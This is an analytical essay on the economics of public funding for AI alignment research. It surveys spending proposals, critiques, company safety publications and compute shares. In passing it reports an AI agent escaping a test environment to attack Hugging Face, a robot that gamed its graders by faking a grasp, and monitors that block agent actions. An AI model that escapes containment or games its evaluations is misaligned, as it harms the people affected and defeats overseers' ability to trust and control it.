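Governments could also lower the risk by restricting what companies do, which might cost taxpayers very little. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) argues that governments should fund research because they are often unwilling to regulate. Fox works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin.

In March 2025, he saw AI following the same pattern as the financial crisis and social media, where insiders knew of the dangers years before the public did and politicians had little reason to act until voters cared. In a 2024 survey, 75% of American adults preferred safe development to racing for very powerful AI, but few of them cared enough to put the subject on the political agenda. Companies also had a reason to make themselves hard to regulate later, for example by becoming essential to the economy or the armed forces.

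Public funding for research meets less resistance than restrictions on AI because it forbids nothing, and politicians of any party can defend it as protection against cyberattacks or engineered pandemics. Countries without frontier developers can also take part. Fox concedes that alignment may be unsolvable but thinks a serious attempt would still be worthwhile, because even if a well-funded effort failed, governments would learn something they need to know before deciding what to allow.

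He proposes a Global Alignment Fund. By his rough and deliberately generous estimate, the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, including about $100 million for government safety institutes. If the 11 countries that had set up such institutes or promised to do so gave the fund 1% of their government research and development spending, alignment spending would rise almost tenfold, to nearly $4 billion a year. The countries could run a joint laboratory, pay for separate projects, or give companies tax credits for alignment research. Tax credits would do the least for work that has no commercial value, because companies would choose which research to do.

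Fox's proposal of nearly $4 billion is about 1% of the $310 billion that Jones would have the United States alone spend each year. The smaller sum is an advantage because it doesn't require agreement on the size of the risk, and the field could probably absorb it within a few years.

Part of the argument is now out of date. Fox expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, such as a serious accident or an AI agent that nearly copied itself. The attack on Hugging Face came sixteen months later, and by autumn 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for slower development. Regulation may now be easier than he assumed. If it is, research funding loses its main political advantage, and a government might use a research fund as an excuse not to regulate. In the earlier model of three racing developers, slowing down reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than a fivefold increase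 in the share of computing power for safety. A fund that delayed such a slowdown could easily do more harm than good.

But the two policies can also support each other. A regulator who wants to forbid unsafe models needs a way to recognise them, and Fox's point that a failed research effort is informative also applies when regulation is possible.

### From society to government

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) notes that Jones never says who should do the spending. Jones's typical person pays for safety and enjoys the whole benefit, unlike real people. In the earlier worked example, a project that cut the risk by 0.1 points was worth $10,000 to each American, but a citizen who sent $10,000 to a laboratory would make almost no difference to their own safety. Shulman and Thornley similarly observe that few people have a personal interest in working for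 a safer world, even though many would benefit from one. A tax solves this problem because everyone pays at once.

This shows why somebody must be able to compel payment, but not yet that the money should come from taxpayers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that makes a developer move computing power into safety research. The scenario has the same 18 months and 75% chance of catastrophe as the model of three racing developers. At first the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.

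Taking the extra computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Over the 18 months, customers lose services worth about two months of what they would otherwise have received. Taking the computing power from capability research delays better models but also gives safety researchers more time. Which source is cheaper depends mainly on how much of the computing power customers could use once capability research ends. Using one developer's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that capability research would be the cheaper source. Under either option, the government would pay only for the regulator.

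Public funding therefore makes most sense for research that a government can't order companies to do. A government can require a developer to run more safety experiments, but it can hardly order one to come up with a new theory or to look hard for evidence that its own product is a bad idea. Someone other than the developer has to choose that kind of research. The industry could still provide the money. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips that train AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Developers and their customers would then bear the cost, while a public body would choose the research.

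General taxation has two advantages over such a levy. It draws on the wider public, who benefit from the research even if they never use AI. It also lets a government start within its existing budget while it debates the rate of the levy. The government doesn't need to settle the best size for the budget first, because a single project is justified if it is worth more than it costs.

Chevalier suggests that, on the natural reading of the model, each country would pay a share of the cost proportional to its GDP. Some projects are worthwhile only if countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

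Even a country of 5 million people that values a life at $5 million would gain $25 billion from cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it could sensibly pay for the $2 billion project by itself. But it would do better if another country paid, and Chevalier expects countries to wait for each other. Voters may not press their governments to act, either. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. Chevalier also doubts that governments will spend as much as the standard value of life implies, since American spending on asteroid defence falls far short of that.

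## The case against government funding

The arguments for large public spending all depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe and a guess at how much the spending would lower it. Some critics trust neither number. Others accept that the risk is serious but expect governments to neglect it just as companies do, fund research that would have happened anyway, or accidentally speed up the AI race. Even the most careful critics want governments to fund some research on AI risks, so they disagree with supporters mostly about how much to spend and on what.

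### A risk too speculative to budget for

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did, with its effects taking decades. They also argue that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) objects to basing policy on probabilities of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds of a hand from the rules. Nobody has such records or rules for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. The paper also points out that governments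 have to set priorities and give little attention to some conceivable risks, such as an alien invasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they propose helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws, and having suppliers of synthetic biology products screen for dangerous orders. These measures would be useful even if attackers never used AI. They also work whichever model an attacker has, which matters because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

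Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is cybersecurity. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they became a core part of defence because defenders could use them too. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites. But people could repair those websites afterwards, so the precedent is better evidence about misuse than about an AI system that escapes control for good.

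Resilience also costs public money. Governments would have to pass laws, allocate funds and coordinate many agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor think the US government does badly. They want more money for research on AI risks too, and their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls research funding an area where "compromise is healthy". They complain that safety researchers concentrate on what models could do, while hardly anyone studies how criminals and terrorists actually use them. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them.

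This objection is about the size and division of the budget. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, with about 3% for AI and most of the rest for preventing pandemics, is fairly close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat funding more leniently than restrictions, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, whereas a research grant takes only tax money.

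The case for a small programme does not depend on a precise probability either. Suppose a $2 billion programme removes 1% of the risk of extinction. At $10 million per life, it is worth its cost to Americans if the risk is above about 1 in 17,000, which is far below most expert estimates. A $310 billion programme with the same effect would be worth its cost only if the risk were at least 0.9%, and experts disagree about whether it is that high. The objection is therefore much stronger against Jones's budgets than against a modest one.

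The 1% reduction in risk is itself a guess. If the $2 billion removed only 0.01% of the risk, the risk would have to be at least about 0.6% for the programme to be worthwhile. Nobody has records that would show how much of the risk the programme would remove, and this may be harder to estimate than the risk itself.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, replied that if forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that strong precautions are unnecessary. Leigh makes a stronger argument in his Australian Treasury lecture. He argues that when a loss would be final, uncertainty is a reason to do more to prevent it, because nobody could learn from the failure and try again. By itself, this argument would also justify a large budget against alien invasions, so it has to be combined with some evidence that the danger is real.

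The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides a little evidence. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that the attacking agent carried out more than 17,000 actions over several days. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought it was the first attack of its kind by something so autonomous, but he also attributed it to engineers' mistakes. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than the decisions of OpenAI's managers risk giving the company a defence.

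If they are right, the first remedy is to hold the company responsible, which takes investigators more than alignment researchers. But the agents also did something nobody had asked for, even if managers are to blame for weak containment. The attack is very little evidence about the probability of extinction, but it does show that AI agents can escape a test environment and do harm. There is no comparable evidence about aliens.

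Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to the others. This leaves a gap in their case, because research on existential risk is a kind of insurance against the worst few per cent of outcomes. Even if they are right that AI will most likely spread slowly and remain under control, research on how people might lose control could still be worth paying for.

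### Prevention wins few votes

Companies neglect catastrophic risks partly because they bear only a fraction of the loss, but politicians also have weak incentives to address them. Leigh, himself a politician, explains in the Australian Treasury lecture that a government that prevents a disaster by improving AI oversight can't show voters what it prevented. Rescue efforts after a disaster are far more visible. Individual voters also gain almost nothing from studying existential risk, since each has so little influence over it.

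Governments may fail to prepare for a risk even after repeated warnings. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all showed that a new disease could spread quickly, yet in early 2020 many rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests.

Chevalier uses asteroids to estimate how far governments fall short. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first it provided hardly any money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 a spacecraft called DART changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier then works out what value the US government implicitly placed on an American life:

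1. Each year there is about a 1 in 700,000 chance of an asteroid strike that could end civilisation, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a smaller one that would cause mass casualties locally. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so a smaller asteroid has about a 1 in a million chance of striking it. Together these risks come to about 2.4 in a million a year.
2. She guesses that the American programme has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000.
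3. For 340 million people, the reduction saves about 4,100 lives on average. The programme cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

Chevalier compares this with $7.5 million per life, which she takes as Jones's benchmark, and concludes that the government spent as if a life were worth a tenth of that.

The calculation overstates the gap by treating a smaller asteroid that hit the United States as killing everyone there. If only the civilisation-ending asteroids count, and they kill every American, the programme saves about 2,400 lives at $1.2 million each. The true cost per life is somewhat higher, since some people might survive. On the other hand, Chevalier counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction she assumes is permanent.

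A low cost per life also does not prove that a government spends too little, because that depends on how much protection the next dollar would buy. Smoke alarms save lives cheaply, but a family whose alarms all work has no reason to buy ten more. Chevalier assumes the next dollar would buy as much protection as the first, but acknowledges that it might buy less. The table is based on the more cautious assumption that each further halving of the remaining risk would cost another $3 billion.

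| Halving of the risk | Cost per life on Chevalier's figures | Cost per life if only civilisation-ending asteroids count |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.7 million | $1.2 million |
| Second | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Third | $2.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Fourth | $5.9 million | $9.9 million |
| Fifth | $11.8 million | $19.8 million |

If a life is valued at $7.5 million, the government should have paid for three or four halvings, costing $9 billion to $12 billion, and it spent about a quarter to a third of the right amount. That shortfall is smaller than if it had spent only a tenth, but it is still large for a programme that voters like. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be a top priority.

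Chevalier suggests two explanations. People might consider extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, which would make the usual value of a life the wrong measure and weaken the case for very large budgets. Or they might want more protection but be unable to judge whether the government is doing enough about such a small risk. The survey fits the second explanation better, although respondents can easily support a programme they are not asked to pay for.

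Judging a programme on AI risk would be even harder. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, and they could see that DART moved one, but nobody can measure how much a year of alignment research has lowered the risk. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept planetary defence spending in their 2026 budgets but had cut spending on AI risk.

### Waiting for other countries

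Many countries benefit from asteroid defence while paying little or nothing for it. Europe spent about $398 million on Hera, a spacecraft that will examine the results of DART. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and that other countries spend next to nothing. Countries might treat alignment research the same way, each hoping another will fund it.

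But the United States paid for DART anyway, and the $2 billion research project in the earlier example would also be worth funding even if one country paid for all of it. Free-riding is therefore more likely to delay such projects than to stop them.

Competition between countries is a stronger argument against limiting AI development than against funding research. If the United States slowed down, other countries might take more risks to catch up, and the world would be no safer. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (2026), describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and may end up with the worst outcome. He still thinks the United States should seek a global agreement, and that it has no reason to develop AI at full speed even without one. A country that pays for research on existential risk gives up much less than one that limits development,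 because its companies can keep developing AI.

The objection that governments neglect prevention is a reason to expect them to spend too little, but it is not an argument against the money they do spend. The American asteroid programme was late and small but, by Chevalier's estimate, it halved the risk. American scientists are also taking part in Hera, so some cooperation is possible. The objection matters mainly to donors, who would be unwise to leave the field just because a government has promised to enter it.

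### Paying for work that would happen anyway

A research grant achieves little if someone else would have paid for the same project. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations on supporting alignment research. It warns that public money for alignment work that mainly makes AI more useful might only replace work that companies would have done themselves.

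In the worked example, four companies could split the cost of a $2 billion project and each still gain more than it spent. If a government pays for the project first, each company saves $500 million, and the public may be no safer than if the companies had paid. The spending then amounts to a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, which is not a loss to society as a whole but is a poor use of a safety budget. This objection does not apply to the $100 billion project, because no group of companies would ever fund it and public money would therefore not displace private spending.

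Displacing donors is less of a problem. If a government funds a study that Coefficient Giving had planned to support, Coefficient Giving can spend its money on the next project on its list. The public grant still adds to total funding, even though the study would have gone ahead without it.

Some projects would also be worth funding even with a lot of displacement. If only a fifth of the money for the $2 billion project adds anything, the cost per life saved rises from about $250 to $1,250, which is still less than the roughly $5,000 for GiveWell's recommended charities.

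More immediately, public money might mostly bid up researchers' pay. Suppose 1,000 researchers cost $400,000 each per year, and new public money doubles the field's annual budget from $400 million to $800 million. How much more research this buys depends on how many people the higher pay attracts.

| A 10% rise in pay attracts | Researchers after the budget doubles | Yearly cost of each |
|---|---|---|
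| Nobody new | 1,000 | $800,000 |
| About 5% more researchers | 1,260 | $635,000 |
| About 20% more researchers | 1,590 | $504,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, but in the first year or two the field is probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom, since people need time to train. Higher pay would also make it harder for universities and small non-profits to keep their staff. Over a longer period, higher pay helps somewhat by giving mathematicians and engineers in other fields a reason to switch.

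The worry about pay is a reason to start small and grow, and to spend part of the money on computing power. It would rule out public funding entirely only if money could attract no new researchers and buy nothing else useful, and neither seems true. Guest and colleagues mention a related view, that alignment research may become easier later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems and use better AI to help them. But the people who would do that later work have to start learning now, so even someone who holds this view should want to fund their training.

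### Alignment research could speed up the race

Alignment also makes AI more useful to customers, so some people worry that publicly funded alignment research would make AI more profitable and speed up the race. Guest and colleagues identify four ways such research could increase the risk from AI.

They call the first the relative progress problem. Safeguards need to improve faster than dangerous capabilities, but some alignment research may improve capabilities more than safeguards. For example, training on human ratings made GPT-4 more useful, which may have helped OpenAI earn more money to spend on later models. More useful models can also help develop their successors. Interpretability research can suggest better model designs, and one team credited it with inspiring a way for models to handle longer texts. Researchers might also present capability work as safety work to get a grant,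 which is easiest when a grant programme is large and vaguely defined.

Even talking about the danger can backfire. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started their companies partly because they were concerned about large-scale AI risks.

Guest and colleagues think that incidental discoveries may not speed up capabilities much, because so many people are already working on capabilities deliberately. Spending figures support this, since a public programme of $1 billion a year would be less than 0.2% of the capital spending that four technology firms planned for 2026. It would, however, be about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety, security and training that year. A single finding can also have an effect out of proportion to its funding, as training on human ratings did.

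Alignment research could also create a false sense of security. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot to grasp objects, using human judgments of whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A government might allow the release of an AI system that passed a safety test in a similar way. Fixes that work on current models could make people complacent about future ones. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that misbehaved openly. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft not fixing Sydney before release, because the chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. To avoid false confidence, they recommend outside audits and want researchers to say whether a method is likely to work on more capable models.

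Research could also do harm by making an AI system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a $1 trillion company would earn $50 billion from releasing a model and lose everything in a catastrophe. The company gains from the release if the risk of catastrophe is below about 5%, so it withholds a model with a 10% risk. If alignment research then lowers the risk to 1%, the company releases the model. The public faced no risk from the model while it was unused, but now faces an expected loss of $34 trillion in American lives alone. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. They propose licensing, so that a regulator could block such a release.

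The valley exists only if the company would have held back its AI system without the research. If the company is in a race and would have released the system at a 10% risk anyway, the same research cuts the risk to the public to 1%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress can even make firms more willing to hold back.

These cases can be hard to tell apart. For example, OpenAI decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and release a successor after more training. Whether this made the public safer depends on whether the extra training also fixed faults that the tests could not detect.

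The last of the four is the bad principal problem. Even a perfectly obedient AI system is dangerous if it obeys a person or organisation with bad aims, such as a dictatorship that wants to watch all its citizens. Alignment research can't solve this, because the system is doing what its owner intends. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful models away from bad principals by controlling access to large computing clusters and protecting the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In 2023, someone with a copy of the weights could remove most of a language model's safety features for a few hundred dollars.

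They mainly advise funders to choose the projects that reduce risk the most relative to how much they make AI more useful. One example is research on AI systems that avoid gaining more power than a task requires. Another is building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study how such failures work. Companies have less commercial reason to do this work, so public money spent on it is less likely to replace theirs.

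The rule is not easy to apply. Research on honesty could help expose a deceptive model, but it could also give customers more accurate answers. Some reviewers of the paper disagreed with its examples. Guest and colleagues therefore want applicants to explain in detail how their projects reduce risk, and outside experts to look for flaws in the explanations. They suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, though they concede this would make the findings harder to check and build on. Choosing projects also gets harder as the budget grows, because the best ones get funded first and the next ones are closer to ordinary product development.

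The worry about speeding up the race would count against all public funding of alignment research only if even the best projects advanced dangerous capabilities more than safety. Guest and colleagues do not believe this, and expect large benefits if funders choose carefully. Someone who did believe it could still support public money for society's defences, such as better screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, which doesn't make any AI model more capable.

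## What companies study and what they leave out

The claim that AI companies underinvest in safety research may mean that they spend little, that they spend less than society would want, or that they study the wrong topics. Each can be true without the others. For example, a company might spend as much as society would want but put all of it into teaching chatbots not to insult people. Published papers give some evidence of what companies study, and figures for computing power give some evidence of how much they spend. Neither is enough to determine how much society would want them to spend, because that depends on how far additional research would lower the risk.

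### The 2024 survey of company papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and used a program to search a preprint server for titles with safety-related terms. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked at that company, and if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

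They found 80 such papers. They put each in the category that fitted best, judging by the title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | What the researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
| Interpretability | Work out what a model believes and how it reasons from its internal patterns | 19 |
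| Robustness | Stop models from failing on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce any tendency to gather power | 3 |
| Honesty | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at selected dangerous tasks | 2 |
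| Model organisms | Create misaligned models on purpose in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI | Limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

The top four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. The count gives a small paper the same weight as a project that took years, and it leaves out unpublished research. Companies probably do more robustness research than the count shows, since publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. The survey also didn't count capability papers, so it doesn't show what share of the companies' research concerned safety.

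### What the companies had reason to study

Delaney and colleagues allowed for unpublished work by asking how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its models.

Human feedback makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more helpful. But some human feedback methods, such as having two AI systems argue while a person judges the debate, are years from practical use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods they could use sooner, so even the most popular category of research may include neglected work.

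Research on preventing AI systems from seeking power has much less commercial appeal. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to plan and pursue its targets persistently, so weakening those tendencies might make it worse at its job. Most of the danger would also come from future systems, so the research does little for a company's reputation today.

Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well, because few customers notice it, yet it has the second-largest number of papers. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the company's values and history. This is some evidence that companies don't choose topics only for profit. It also means that much of the published work depended on one company's priorities.

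Companies have good reasons to study safety evaluations, but they and the outside testers they pay also have a reason to make the tests easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and donors to support this research no matter how much companies spend on it.

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" predicts that work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside support. It found few or no papers from companies on each topic, and it predicts that companies won't gain much more reason to work on them.

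The survey doesn't show that the companies chose the wrong topics, because it did not assess how promising each topic was. If nobody can prove anything useful about a large language model, companies are right to ignore formal proofs. A government that funds research in a nearly empty category is less likely to duplicate company research, but the research may still not be worth funding.

### Changes since the survey

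The survey found no papers on controlling untrusted AI, but companies now practise it every day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes running models in isolated environments during research and closely monitoring those used internally.

Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and refers about 50 cases a week to people.

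This change has a simple commercial reason, which is that a company that lets thousands of agents work on its own computers needs to stop them from damaging its systems. So companies do take up neglected topics, but perhaps only once they have the problem themselves, which would be too late for a failure that came without warning.

The prediction about multi-agent safety may also be out of date. The joint attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents gave every developer a reason to study how agents behave in groups. Anthropic's second system already looks for problems that develop gradually across several agents. But detecting such problems is easier than understanding why they arise, and a company can monitor for them without researching their causes.

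The smallest categories can change quickly. Model organisms had only one paper, so one more would have doubled the count. Because the survey covers company research only up to mid-2024, it is a poor guide to what is neglected now.

Competition can also affect which projects get computing power. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers have to ask top executives for computing power. People close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused, or got too little to test their ideas.

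Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. But Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that research and development of every kind took only about half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025. Both claims can be true only if the split of computing power changed or OpenAI counts nearly all its research as long-term. OpenAI's long-term plans include an automated researcher, which could advance capabilities as much as safety. The dispute is about long-term research in general, so it is only indirect evidence that safety research lost resources.

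### Safety's share of computing power

Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the true contribution to safety may be higher.

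This figure is easy to confuse with two others from OpenAI, both of which happen to be 20%.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 20%, OpenAI, 2023 | A pledge to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years |
| About 20%, OpenAI, 2026 | The extra computing power it takes to monitor a model, on top of what the model uses |
| About 6%, Anthropic, July 2026 | Safety's share of the computing power for AI research in one week |
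| About 12%, Anthropic, July 2026 | Safety's share of the computing power for research carried out by AI in the same week |

The 2023 pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured at the time. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total.

The second figure, from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is the extra compute used for monitoring. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it isn't the share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers that goes to alignment. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces text, and refer anything suspicious to AI agents that investigate further. This monitoring is a running cost. It may prevent accidents, but most of the spending doesn't pay for new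 research.

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the 6% share from the July week was typical, about $350 million of that went to safety. Coefficient Giving committed about the same amount in all of 2025. So at least one company spends a lot on safety research, even though it is a small share of its AI spending.

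The estimate is rough because internal use includes more than research and one week may not be typical. It also leaves out salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people. Theoretical work, for example, might use almost no computing power.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's role in research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power, but not staff figures, which would help. Its figure for safety's share of computing power doesn't separate research on extinction from research on less serious risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish a comparable figure, so we can't say whether companies in general spend little on safety research. Anthropic suggests that other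 companies could report the same measures, but there is no standard method yet.

### Whether society would want a larger share

Whether a share of computing power is too small depends on what researchers would learn from another experiment and how much it would reduce the risk, so even 6% could be too much in some cases and 50% too little in others.

In Gan's model, which is a rough guide, customers give up about two months' worth of services and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Safety research starts with 5% of computing power, slightly more than the roughly 4% that Anthropic's figures imply. Part of the reduction comes from doing more of the safety research early. With a constant share of 14.8%, customers would give up the same amount of services, but the chance would fall only to 57.7%.

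Someone who thinks 75% is far too high can start from a 5% chance of catastrophe, which the same early sacrifice lowers to 2.6%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $81 trillion to Americans. The lost services would cost about $5 trillion even if they were worth two months of US output. Society would therefore want more safety research unless that research is less than about a fifteenth as effective as the model assumes.

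The result depends mostly on Gan's assumption about how effective safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value to match a forecasting group's judgment that better safeguards could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The spending figures are therefore consistent with the claim that companies spend less than society would want, but they can't prove it without a guess about how effective the research is.

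The extra computing power could also come from capability research, but slowing that research delays when the computing power it uses becomes available to customers. If customers could use all of it, their share would rise from 45% to 95%, so they would lose a lot from any delay. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45% and they would lose little.

The break-even share is 63.5%. Below it, capability research is the cheaper source. At this point in the calculation customers have 35.2% of the computing power, and the model values their services by its square root. A rise to 63.5% would make the services worth

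√(63.5 / 35.2) − 1 ≈ 34%

more. If finishing the research would bring customers a larger gain than that, they are better off giving up some computing power now than waiting longer.

The answer changes for a developer that already puts more than about 64% of its computing power into capability research. Taking a little computing power away from that research then slows progress so slightly that it is the better place to take it from, whatever customers could use later. At Anthropic, at least 73% of spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%.

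Anthropic says that demand exceeds its available computing power. Gan infers that Anthropic turns away some paying business to keep computing power for research. If so, the company already gives up revenue for research. It could give safety a larger share of its computing power by taking from capability research instead of from customers, although it might then lose its lead over rivals.

An outside auditor would struggle to check such a change because Anthropic plans its computing power as a whole, not by individual task, and the 6% comes from its best effort to label one week's work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and independent auditors but doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

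The labels for safety research matter if a government wants to require a minimum share of it. Gan tested fixed rules against 13 assumptions about how safety research works. When safety research did not also advance capabilities, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice. When it did advance capabilities, the difference reached 5.9 points. A regulator would gain more from knowing whether a project also advances capabilities than from knowing exactly how productive it is.

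### Research by AI agents

Safety research could also become much cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which Claude models carried out a safety research project. Nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum. They worked for a total of 800 hours, used about $18,000 of computing power and closed 97% of the gap between initial performance on the task and the target. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

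At $400,000 a year each, two researchers cost about $15,000 a week, not counting their computing power. The agents therefore made about four times as much progress for roughly the same money. If a whole research programme cost a quarter as much, the $2 billion project in the earlier worked example would cost $500 million, and a company would gain from paying for it alone. The $100 billion project would still cost $25 billion, far too much even for four companies together.

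One demonstration can't support such a broad forecast. The task had a score, so the agents could try many ideas and see which worked. Nobody has a way to score explanations of why alignment is hard, or predictions of how a model would behave if people could no longer stop it. The agents doing the research could also be misaligned, and if people relied on other AI systems to check the results, those systems might miss the same mistakes the agents did.

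Automation also makes capability research faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether safety research is keeping up.

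The 12% figure is slightly encouraging because safety made up a larger share of the research AI carried out than of Anthropic's research as a whole. But a company might avoid even an $18,000 experiment if the result could delay a product.

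## What governments have funded and what came of it

Fox proposed raising the world's spending on alignment research to nearly $4 billion a year. Governments spend far less than that. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, two of the main public bodies that test frontier models, have a combined budget of about $90 million a year, which has to cover testing as well as research.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until 2026, is part of the US Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million, or £60 million.

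Britain spends about $1.15 per person a year on its AI Security Institute, and the United States spends about 3 cents on its counterpart, CAISI. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million, CAISI would be worth its yearly cost if it lowered each American's risk of death by one in 340 million.

Britain spends eight times as much as the United States, with a fifth of the population and far fewer frontier developers. This differs from asteroid defence, and it is odd if countries mainly wait for each other to pay. One explanation is that a government can gain influence from the research as well as safety. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain as trying to stay relevant as an "honest broker" although it lags behind the United States and China in building advanced models.

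### Britain's AI Security Institute

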